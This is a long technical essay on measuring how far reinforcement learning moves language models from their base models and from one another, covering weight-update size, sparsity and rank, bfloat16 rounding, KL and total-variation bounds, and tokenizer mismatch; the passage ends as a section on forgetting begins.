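# Measuring how far reinforcement learning moves language models from their base models and from one another

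## Two different questions: distance from the base and distance between models

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of training methods in which a system attempts a task repeatedly, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after the model has learned to imitate a huge amount of text. RL is now a standard way to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work where someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

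Two questions about reinforcement learning are how far it moves a model from its base model and whether it makes separately trained models more or less alike. Simple arithmetic shows that the answer to the first does not determine the answer to the second. The two are easy to confuse because both require a distance between two models, and often the same distance measure is used for both.

### What there is to compare

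A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute its output probabilities, one for each token that could come next. To generate a response, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

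A researcher can compare two models at any of these levels, and the results may differ between levels. Models with quite different weights can produce nearly the same outputs. Saying that two models are "far apart" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the level, the measure and, for activations and outputs, the texts on which both models ran.

### From imitation to reward

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate existing text. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the result with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, supplied the name and then continued with text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further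 training, answered in two sentences.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same method on different text, training the model to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses, one of which a judge preferred. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs that developers collected beforehand. It adjusts the weights to raise the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

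RL is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just written. When the goal is to please people, developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a response, and use its predictions as the score. Training can exploit errors in these predictions, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence is an asymmetric measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

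In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model and checks, for example, whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable.

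The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 family of open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, then trained them on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, then went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Another version, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from long-document training to RLVR.

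The base model is the checkpoint (the saved state of the weights) from which the RL stage under study starts, and its RL-tuned descendant is the model that RL produces from it. The base for Olmo 3 Think has already been through SFT and DPO, while the base for RL-Zero has been through neither. Even the RL-Zero base was not trained purely to imitate web text, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the midtraining data. A distance from "the base" can therefore cover a short stretch of training or a long one, depending on the study.

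"RL" needs the same care, because some papers count DPO as RL. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven "widely-used RL algorithms", but four of them are DPO and its relatives ORPO, KTO and SimPO, which the paper's own table marks as neither on-policy nor online. Lambert classifies DPO as "Not an RL algorithm". That usage is safer for measuring what RL changes, because training a model on its own attempts may well move it differently from training it on a fixed collection of text. For example, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that the content of different models' answers kept growing more alike during preference optimization, while some differences of form widened. The preference stage in the pipelines it traced was DPO, so that finding is not yet evidence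 about RL.

### Four quantities

A lineage is one pretraining run and every model that descends from it. B1 and B2 are base models from different lineages at the same stage of training, and R1 and R2 are their RL-tuned descendants. d(X, Y) is the distance between models X and Y on a chosen measure.

Drift is the distance between a base and its own descendant. There are two drifts here:

δ1 = d(B1, R1) and δ2 = d(B2, R2)

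Cross-lineage distance is d(B1, B2) before RL and d(R1, R2) after it. Excess divergence is the change from one to the other:

E = d(R1, R2) − d(B1, B2)

It is positive when RL pulls the lineages apart and negative when RL brings them together.

The noise floor is the distance that chance alone produces. If R1 and R1′ are two models trained from B1 with the same recipe, differing only in random seed, the noise floor is d(R1, R1′), preferably averaged over several such pairs. If E is no larger than the noise floor, there is little reason to think that the difference between the lineages contributed to E.

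Papers use "drift" in different ways. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) follows the usage above, measuring KL divergence between a reasoning model and the instruction-tuned model it came from. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines language drift as KL divergence from human language. A model could score high on this measure without having moved from its base, if the base was already far from how people write.

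### How drift and divergence come apart

Suppose we only care whether a model opens its answer to some question with "yes" or "no". We measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two options, this is the gap between the two models' probabilities of "yes". The table gives those probabilities before and after RL for three imaginary pairs of models.

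| Case | B1 → R1 | B2 → R2 | Drifts | Distance before RL | Distance after RL | Excess divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drifts, models part | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.20 |
| Large drifts, models meet | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.90 → 0.52 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.02 | −0.78 |
| Large drifts, gap unchanged | 0.10 → 0.80 | 0.20 → 0.90 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

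The pair with the smallest drifts is the only one that RL drove apart. The pair with the largest drifts ended exactly as far apart as it began. Drift is a length and carries no direction, and direction is what decides whether two models meet or part. (In real networks directions can differ a great deal: *GRRR* (2026) compared RL-tuned models that shared a base and found weight changes at nearly right angles, with cosines between 0.003 and 0.037.)

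Drift does put a ceiling on excess divergence, provided that d is a true metric. A metric is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, on which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from R1 to R2 by way of both bases is a detour, so

d(R1, R2) ≤ d(R1, B1) + d(B1, B2) + d(B2, R2)

Subtracting d(B1, B2) from both sides gives E ≤ δ1 + δ2. Going from B1 to B2 by way of both descendants gives, in the same manner, −E ≤ δ1 + δ2. Together:

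|E| ≤ δ1 + δ2

The change in cross-lineage distance is at most the sum of the two drifts. The first two rows of the table reach this limit, so no tighter general bound exists. If both drifts are tiny, we know without comparing the descendants that RL cannot have changed the models' similarity much on that measure. The bound allows almost any change when the drifts are large. It also applies to the noise floor, since two runs from one base start at distance zero and can end no further apart than the sum of their drifts. The bound does not carry over from one measure to another, so a small drift in weights does not limit the distance between outputs in this way.

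The bound does not hold for KL divergence, which is not a metric, although many papers report drift in KL. For distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the sum of P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outcomes y. Suppose two bases both give "yes" a probability of 0.10, and one RL run raises this to 0.50 while the other lowers it to 0.01. The KL divergences of the descendants from their bases are 0.51 and 0.07, which sum to 0.58. The KL divergence between the descendants is 1.61 in one direction and 0.64 in the other, and both exceed that sum. KL depends on ratios of probabilities, and 0.50 is fifty times 0.01. In total variation, the drifts are 0.40 and 0.09, and the distance between the descendants is 0.49, which equals the sum of the drifts and so satisfies the bound.

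By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Two small KL drifts from the base therefore limit how far apart the models can be in total variation, though not in KL.

### Why the second question is in dispute

Networks trained to imitate similar data often develop similar internal representations. The best-known statement of this is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes it, networks represent things more similarly as they grow, even across different kinds of data such as images and text, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The evidence partly supports this claim. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models agree robustly about which inputs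 are close neighbours, but it also cites earlier work in which the degree of similarity varied substantially with training conditions and with the measure used.

People disagree about whether the convergence attributed to pretraining also holds for training that rewards outcomes. JDP's essay *Varieties of Doom* argues that models seem to learn similar things across different training runs and tasks, as long as their data describe the same material universe. It grants that models could agree in how they describe the world and still have different goals. A reply posted under the essay objects that RL lacks the convergence properties of pretraining on one giant dataset, because it trains a model on its own random samples, tends to reinforce whatever the model has already begun to do, and often gets stuck in local optima.

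I think the better reason to expect divergence is that models can reach the same outcome by different means. This applies even when RL works as intended.

A model trained by imitation has a particular text to match, whereas a reward for correct answers is the same however the model reaches them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, built a toy task with this property, in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and is rewarded for naming any digit of the same parity. Given a picture of a 4, the network gets the same reward whether it always answers "4", always answers "8" or mixes the two. Behaviour that doesn't affect the reward is even less constrained. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two closely matched fine-tuned models learned the same arithmetic task equally well under RL, yet one model's tendency to refuse requests fell by 16.9 points and the other's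 by 6.1.

The opposing reason is that RL starts from what imitation built and tends to stay near it. In RL, a model learns only from responses it produces, and it produces those that its base already made reasonably probable. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this. When the reward is simply right or wrong, and under some idealizing assumptions about which distributions the model can represent, on-policy RL converges on whichever always-correct policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. In their experiments with an already fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter base, RL moved less in KL than SFT at equal performance on the new task, even without an explicit KL penalty. They leave open whether this holds for the largest models.

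Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that the problems RL improves performance on are reproducible within one base model and largely different across base models. Anthropic's *Persona Selection Model* expresses confidence that characters learned in pretraining are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence about how much of that behaviour they explain. The longer post, *The Persona Selection Model*, lists as an open question whether models remain persona-like as RL scales up.

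Even if RL keeps each model near its base, it may not keep separate models near each other. If a model can represent any policy, the always-correct policy nearest its base is the base with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. In the earlier example of a picture of a 4, say B1 gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" a probability of 0.1, and the odd digits, which are wrong, the remaining 0.6. B2 swaps the probabilities of "4" and "8" but otherwise matches B1. After RL, R1 answers "4" and R2 answers "8" three times in four. The total variation distance between the two models has grown from 0.2 to 0.5, even though each run reached the correct policy closest to its own base.

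If the bases instead agree on the even digits and differ only in their mistakes, with B1 putting its 0.6 on "3" and B2 on "5", the distance between the models falls from 0.6 before RL to zero after it. In this idealized account, RL increases the differences between models' right answers and removes the differences between their wrong ones. The sign of the excess divergence therefore depends on which kind of difference the bases had more of.

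## Comparing the weights

The most direct way to measure what RL changed is to subtract the base model's weights from the RL-trained model's. Both models have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Unlike differences in activations or outputs, differences in weights do not depend on which texts researchers feed to the models.

Subtracting one model's weights from another's is a good way to measure drift, although some well-known findings from this method depend on how computers round numbers. The method fails almost completely for models from different lineages.

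### Size, sparsity and rank

Most weights in a language model are in matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. Let W be a matrix in the base model, W′ the same matrix after RL, and ΔW = W′ − W the update. Researchers usually summarize ΔW by its size, sparsity or rank.

Relative L2 change measures size:

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the base has only two weights, 3 and 4, and RL changes them to 3 and 4.05, then ‖W‖ is 5, ‖ΔW‖ is 0.05 and the relative change is 0.01. The measure doesn't depend on which weights changed or in which direction, so changing the 3 to 2.95 instead and leaving the 4 unchanged would give the same result. It also counts all weights equally, although a model's outputs may depend heavily on some and barely on others.

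Update sparsity is the share of weights that did not change, which is one half in this example. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, researchers choose a tolerance and count any smaller difference as zero. All larger differences count equally, so a weight that moved just above the tolerance counts the same as one that changed sign.

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in it. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and produces one pattern in the outgoing ones. Each piece has a strength, called its singular value, and the rank is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. A piece therefore adds one to the rank even if it is a million times weaker than the strongest.

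The sparsity of an update does not determine its rank. A large identity matrix is sparse but has full rank, while a matrix filled with ones has no zeros but has rank 1.

### How much RL changes

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. RL, which they define broadly enough to include DPO, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. For the on-policy runs alone, the range was 68.5% to 86.0%. The highest figure in that range came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL from a base without SFT. Most of the other bases had gone through SFT before RL.

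The changes were spread across the layers. Updates to nearly all matrices were similarly sparse, except that the layer normalization weights (which rescale activations) hardly moved. The updates were also almost full-rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in the four models checked.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights matter to training. They recorded which weights a full run had changed, went back to the starting model, and repeated the run with all other weights frozen. With an on-policy algorithm called PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems and the full run scored 69.8%. The two models agreed on 90.5% of weights to within 0.00001 and on all weights to within 0.0001. Agreement to within 0.0001 is a weak test, however, because the learning rate was only 0.0000005. The usual optimizers move a weight by roughly the learning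 rate at each step, so moving it by 0.0001 would take about 200 steps in the same direction.

They also tested whether separate runs from one base model change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that one run changed also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. These runs appear to have used DPO, so they are limited evidence about RL. A DPO run and a PRIME run on different data also overlapped well above chance. The overlap was 59.1% or 33.2%, depending on which run's changed weights form the denominator, compared with 23.0% or 12.9% expected by chance.

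*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about RL proper. It compares five RLVR models trained from the same base, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The five runs used different data and, in some cases, different algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The runs therefore have more changes in common than chance would produce, but a large share of the changed positions still differs from run to run.

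In *PRISM*, a midtraining study unrelated to PRIME, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) also measured the size of the change. They midtrained several open models on about 27 billion tokens and then ran RL. In Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM, midtraining produced a relative L2 change of 0.175, about 580 times the 0.0003 produced by RL. In Nemotron-H, a model of similar size with a different architecture, the change was 0.112 from midtraining and 0.0003 from RL. Most of RL's change came in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps.

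Runwal and colleagues also describe midtraining as dense and RL as sparse. They count a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 1% of its own value, and by that definition RL left over 93% of weights unchanged while midtraining left 2% to 9%. This adds less to the L2 figures than it seems to, because completely dense updates of different sizes could produce nearly the same contrast. Suppose training added random noise to every weight, and both the noise and the weights followed bell curves centred on zero. Noise with a relative size of 0.0003 would leave about 98% of weights within 1% of their old values, because only weights very close to zero would move by more than that. Noise with a relative size of 0.175 would leave about 4% within 1%.

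### The rounding objection

Shenfeld and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the sparsity findings. They argue that the unchanged weights are a product of bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that RL software commonly uses to save time and memory. It covers a huge range of magnitudes but holds only two or three significant digits. When they repeated the same training in the more precise float32 format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

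For example, a weight stored in bfloat16 as 0.02002 has 0.01990 and 0.02014 as its nearest neighbours, each about 0.000122 away. It has to move by more than half that gap, about 0.000061, before it rounds to a different value. A common learning rate for RL is 0.000001, so one step moves the weight by about a sixtieth of that distance. If the software keeps the weight only in bfloat16, rounding erases every such step and the weight never changes. If the software also keeps a float32 copy, the steps add up there, and the bfloat16 value changes after about 61 steps in the same direction but stays the same if the steps mostly cancel.

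For a weight of 0.0001, the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers is only 0.0000005, so a step of 0.000001 changes the stored value, although the same step leaves the large weight unchanged.

A fixed tolerance also distorts the measurement. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a small weight that moves by 0.000001 counts as unchanged even though its stored value is different. Mukherjee and colleagues report results for several tolerances. For one model trained with PPO, an on-policy RL algorithm, the unchanged share falls from 80.8% to 52.5% when the tolerance drops from 0.00001 to 0.00000001. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is the same.

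| Study | A weight counts as unchanged if | Unchanged after RL | Unchanged after other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | it moved by at most 0.00001 | 68.5–96.0% (including DPO) | 6–15% (SFT) |
| Zhu and colleagues | its stored bfloat16 value is identical | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% (SFT) |
| Runwal and colleagues | it moved by less than 1% of its value | over 93% | 2–9% (midtraining) |

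Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the sparsity visible but argue that it is not the only cause. The RL software they examined keeps the optimizer's state and accumulates gradients in float32, so each small step is not necessarily lost to rounding. They argue that the larger changes must also fall consistently on certain weights during RL. Still, when they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, as the rounding explanation predicts. Both groups therefore reject the idea that most of the network receives no learning signal during RL.

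RL changes a model's weights much less than SFT or midtraining does, judging by the size of the changes rather than by how many weights stayed the same. The claim that RL leaves most weights untouched holds only for files saved in bfloat16. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes SFT updates as one to two orders of magnitude larger than RL updates. Part of that gap may come from the learning rate, which in that paper was ten times as high for SFT as for RL.

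The training text also helps explain how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Training thus seems to change fewer weights when the model already assigns the text high probability, whether or not there is a reward.

The measured overlap between runs is still valid, but it is harder to interpret. Runs from one base start with the same small weights, and changes to small weights are the easiest to see in bfloat16, so some overlap would appear even if the runs had learned nothing in common. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance. Repeating the measurements in float32, and comparing the sizes and signs of the changes, would show how much of the overlap reflects shared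 learning.

### Which way the update points

Two models can move equally far from their base and still end up far apart. Runwal and colleagues midtrained Granite-3.3 on two mixtures of text, one with science data and one without, and got relative weight changes of 0.175 and 0.177. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, was only 0.52. By these figures, the two midtrained models are about 0.17 apart, nearly as far from each other as each is from the base. After RL, they scored 52.9% and 35.5% on a test of graduate-level science.

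*PRISM* found that RL changes the weights by similar amounts with and without prior midtraining (0.0003 and 0.0004 for Granite-3.3), with a similar spread across types of matrix. It claims the changes are identical, but these measurements don't show that the updates point in the same direction. *GRRR* found that RL updates from a shared base were nearly at right angles to each other, so similar directions are not a safe assumption.

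Singular value decomposition applies to the base matrix W as well as to its update, and the strongest components of W are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR changes a model mostly outside these directions, while SFT changes them directly. Their explanation is that each RL step can change the model's output probabilities only a little, and that a pretrained network has directions in which weights can move without much effect on those probabilities.

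As part of their evidence that RL avoids the principal directions, they report that it barely rotated these directions or changed their strengths in the models they examined, while SFT did both noticeably. The small size of the RL updates partly explains this. They use a theorem that bounds the sine of the rotation angle by the size of the update divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values, so a small enough update cannot rotate well-separated directions much, wherever it points. A better test would compare RL updates with SFT or random updates of the same size.

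They also marked the individual weights that contribute most to the principal directions and found that RL changed these less often than expected by chance. Rounding could produce the same pattern, because such weights tend to be large, and large weights need larger changes before their stored values change. The gap from chance widened when they left out the marked weights that were small, as expected if rounding were the cause.

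Their training experiment is more persuasive because it intervenes on the weights. They ran RL on the 1.5-billion-parameter model several times, varying which weights could change, and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks. Training every weight gave 57.4%. Training only the half most involved in the principal directions gave 53.8%, and training only the other half gave 55.4%. The 1.6-point difference between the halves favours their account but is modest, and the model still learned a good deal when they trained only the half most involved in the principal directions.

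Cai and colleagues decompose the update ΔW instead of the base matrix. For each matrix, they keep only the strongest piece of the update, scale it up until its norm equals the whole update's, and add it to the base. The resulting model averages 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. In a comparison on mathematics problems, the strongest piece recovered all of the performance for DAPO (an RL algorithm similar to GRPO), 62% for DPO and 2.5% for SFT.

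This is compatible with the finding that RL updates have nearly full rank, because rank counts the nonzero singular values regardless of their size. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 update with one singular value of 1 and 999 singular values of 0.161 has full rank, yet its largest singular value is about six times each of the others and equals 19.3% of the whole update's norm. Cai and colleagues report that same average share for DAPO, compared with 7.7% for SFT. Full rank is also a weak finding, since tiny rounding errors scattered over a matrix are enough to give a low-rank update full rank.

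*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a follow-up, specifies the norm as the root of the summed squares, as in relative L2 change. A piece with 19.3% of the whole update's norm has to be scaled up about fivefold to match it. The experiment therefore shows that moving far enough along one direction is sufficient for the gains, but it does not show that the other directions contributed nothing in the original run. Cai and colleagues also found that several of the next-strongest pieces, tested one at a time, improved reasoning substantially.

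The direction of the weight change seems to settle early. Cai and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 40% of a DAPO run to extrapolate the strongest component of that change to the end of training. The extrapolated model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks, against 53.4% for the fully trained model and 46.3% for the model at the 40% mark.

Their result is compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, because the strongest direction of an update can lie far from the strongest directions of the matrix it modifies. Each of these findings describes an update relative to its own base model, so none shows whether two lineages would move towards each other or apart.

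### Why subtraction fails between lineages

Two models can compute exactly the same thing with very different weights. Consider a tiny network with one input x, two neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies x by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the neurons:

Model A: y = 3 · max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −2x)

Model B: y = 5 · max(0, −2x) + 3 · max(0, x)

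Model B is Model A with its two neurons swapped, so both give the same output for every input. If we list the input weights and then the output weights, A is (1, −2, 3, 5) and B is (−2, 1, 5, 3). The relative L2 distance between them is √26/√39, or 0.82, which is more than four times the change that midtraining made to Granite-3.3.

Model C has the weights (1, −2, 3, 0), so it outputs zero for every negative x. Its distance from A is 0.80. By raw weight distance, C is closer to A than B is, even though B behaves identically to A.

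A layer with n neurons has n! possible orders (over 3.6 million for ten neurons). A model's neuron order depends on its random initialization, so two separately initialized models can't be expected to share the same one. This problem doesn't arise among a base model and the models trained from it, because RL starts with the base's neuron order and changes the weights only slightly.

A researcher can correct for this by matching the two models' neurons before subtracting the weights. They score every pair of neurons, one from each model, by how similar their weights or activations are, and an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. The researcher then reorders one model's neurons to match that pairing, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. After this reordering, the distance between A and B is exactly zero.

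Matching by permutation can only undo a reordering, but networks' weights can also differ in other ways that don't affect the output. In Model A, doubling a neuron's input weight from 1 to 2 and halving its output weight from 3 to 1.5 leaves the output unchanged, but no reordering will remove the difference. In a transformer, each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, has a value matrix that writes into a small internal space and an output matrix that reads from it. Zhu and colleagues show that rotating that space in both matrices at once doesn't change what the model computes. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so there may no longer be a one-to-one pairing to find.

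Zhu and colleagues rotated selected layers of a 4-billion-parameter base in this way and then ran RL. In the rotated layers, the overlap between the weights RL changed and those it had changed in the original base fell to chance, while in the untouched layers it stayed high. They take this as causal evidence that the base's structure steers the updates. But the overlap may have fallen simply because rotation changes what each weight position represents, which makes the two sets of changed positions hard to compare.

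There are also differences that no change of coordinates should remove. One model may use several neurons to compute what another computes with one, or it may have learned something the other has not. If two models have different numbers of layers or neurons, their weights cannot be subtracted directly. Distance after matching is an upper estimate of the real difference, because it includes both differences in what the models compute and symmetries that the matching missed.

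Even perfect matching would not make weight distance a useful test of whether RL moves lineages further apart. Suppose two bases have weights with equal norms and unrelated entries. Their weights are then nearly at right angles, so the models are about 1.41 norms apart. If RL moves each by 0.0003 of its norm, as in *PRISM*, the bound |E| ≤ δ1 + δ2 limits the excess divergence to 0.0006 of the norm, or about 0.04% of the distance before RL. Matching may lower the starting distance, but the limit stays at 0.0006 because reordering weights does not change the length of an update.

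Behaviour can change substantially even when the weights change this little. In Nemotron-H, where the relative weight change from RL was also 0.0003, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 61.6% to 83.0%.

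## Comparing output distributions

A model's output distribution determines how likely it is to write a given text, so comparing output distributions measures changes in behaviour more directly than comparing weights does. It can also be used on models with different architectures. However, the result depends on which texts the models are run on, and models that divide text into different tokens don't share a list of possible outputs to compare.

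### Next tokens and whole responses

Suppose a question has three possible answers, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. A base model assigns them probabilities of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), and the RL-tuned version assigns (0.72, 0.18, 0.10). The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.40.

KL divergence has two directions. Forward KL, KL(base‖descendant), is the average of ln(base's probability / descendant's probability) over answers drawn from the base. Reverse KL, KL(descendant‖base), is the average of ln(descendant's probability / base's probability) over answers drawn from the descendant. Here forward KL is 0.51 and reverse KL is 0.37.

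Forward KL is large when the descendant has nearly stopped giving an answer that the base often gave, while reverse KL is large when the descendant often gives an answer that the base almost never gave. This matters for RL because successful training removes wrong answers. If the descendant reached 99% accuracy and kept A four times as likely as B, forward KL would be 1.61 and reverse KL 0.64. At 100% accuracy, reverse KL would be 0.69, but forward KL would be infinite because the descendant would never give C, which the base gives half the time.

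The same definitions apply to whole responses. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it, so the KL divergence between whole responses is the sum of the next-token divergences, each averaged over the partial responses that the first model would write. This sum tends to grow with length, and an average of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over a response of 1,000 tokens, so a figure is hard to interpret without its unit (per token or per response).

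Total variation cannot exceed 1, so it does not add up across tokens. If two models each write 1,000 independent tokens, each either "0" or "1", and one gives "1" a probability of 0.5 while the other gives it 0.6, the total variation between them is 0.1 at each token but above 0.99 for the whole response. For long responses, total variation can be so close to 1 that it barely increases as the models move further apart.

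A small divergence per token is also weak evidence that two models perform alike. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, combine Pinsker's inequality with the sum over tokens to bound how much a model's average reward on a task can change. For a reward between 0 and 1, the change is at most

√(H/2 × average KL per token)

where H is the maximum number of tokens and the old model supplies the responses. With 1,000 tokens and an average of 0.0001, accuracy could still change by 22 percentage points. With an average of 0.01, the bound exceeds 100 points and rules out nothing.

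### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models' whole responses exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to sample responses from one model and average the logarithm of the probability ratio. This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, even though the true value never is. In the example above, each answer of C sampled from the descendant contributes ln(0.10/0.5), or −1.61, to the estimate of reverse KL.

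Amini and colleagues recommend sampling responses as usual but computing the exact next-token divergence, over the whole vocabulary, at every position. The sum is never negative, and they prove that it is never noisier than the usual estimate. They tested it on a GPT-2 model they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. Both methods gave an average KL of 6.76, but with one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.11 for their method and 0.16 for the usual one. Another estimator, common in RL software because it cannot be negative, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It should also be right on average, but a few samples that are far more likely under the original model than under the tuned one can distort it badly.

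KL divergence can also be infinite, because software often discards the least likely tokens before sampling, which sets their probabilities to zero. One remedy is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Its square root is a metric, so excess divergence measured with it cannot exceed the sum of the drifts, as with total variation.

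### Which prompts and whose responses

Comparing two models' next-token predictions requires giving both the same preceding text, so researchers must choose which model generates that text. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team used RL-tuned models' responses to competition mathematics problems. At each position, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the RL-tuned model and its base, the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for a more tightly constrained model called SimpleRL. It was highest near the start of a response and rose again slightly towards the end. A model trained from the same base with SFT differed from the base at many more positions.

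Part of this agreement comes from the text. The positions with little divergence were mostly those where the models were already confident, and numerals and mathematical operators were common among them. Any two competent models would probably agree on many of these tokens. The contrast with SFT is better evidence that RL changed little, although it comes from the same kind of text.

The few positions that did change had a large effect on accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the RL-tuned model's choices during generation gradually raised accuracy to the RL-tuned model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL-tuned model's responses lowered accuracy to the base model's level. Two models can thus have almost identical output distributions on average across positions and still differ greatly in accuracy.

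The result could change if the base model wrote the responses instead. For example, RL might teach a model to stop and check its work, which its base model rarely does. The RL-tuned model's responses would then include many tokens from inside these checks, and once a check had begun, the base model might continue it much as the RL-tuned model would. The base model's own responses would contain few checks, so a comparison on them would mostly measure other differences. For two RL-tuned models from different lineages, neither is the natural choice to write the responses, so it is safest to use responses from both and report the two results separately. Text that neither model wrote favors neither, but it may put both in situations they would never reach on their own.

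The measured divergence also depends on the prompts. A model that has learned only chemistry may show a large divergence on chemistry questions and almost none on poetry. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the task that the model is learning, and *GFT* (2026) measures it on its training data. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) instead uses tasks that the model should retain. It also compares the pretrained model with one that has gone through both SFT and RL, so its figure for RL covers both stages. The figures from these papers are therefore not comparable, even though they all describe distance from a base.

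### Why different tokenizers block the comparison

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outcome, so Amini and colleagues define it for models that share an alphabet of symbols. A base model and its descendant share an alphabet because RL doesn't change the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Models from different developers usually have different alphabets.

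Suppose one model has "Tuesday" as a single token, while the other builds it from "Tues" and "day". If both are certain to write "Tuesday", their next-token distributions have no outcome in common. Treating tokens as outcomes would therefore give a total variation of 1, the maximum, even though the two models write identical text.

A researcher can compare two models on text even if their tokenizers differ, since both assign probabilities to strings of characters. The researcher samples a response from one model, splits it into the other's tokens, and adds up the log-probabilities the other model assigns to them. This gives an estimate for the whole response but doesn't allow a comparison at each position. It is also approximate, because a model can usually produce the same string through several token sequences, and a full calculation would add the probabilities of all of them. A researcher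 can also group responses by final answer and compare how often each answer appears, which works with any tokenizer but ignores everything else in the response.

### KL divergence and forgetting

A distance is more useful if it predicts something else about a model. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the measure of drift that best predicts forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new training did not cover.

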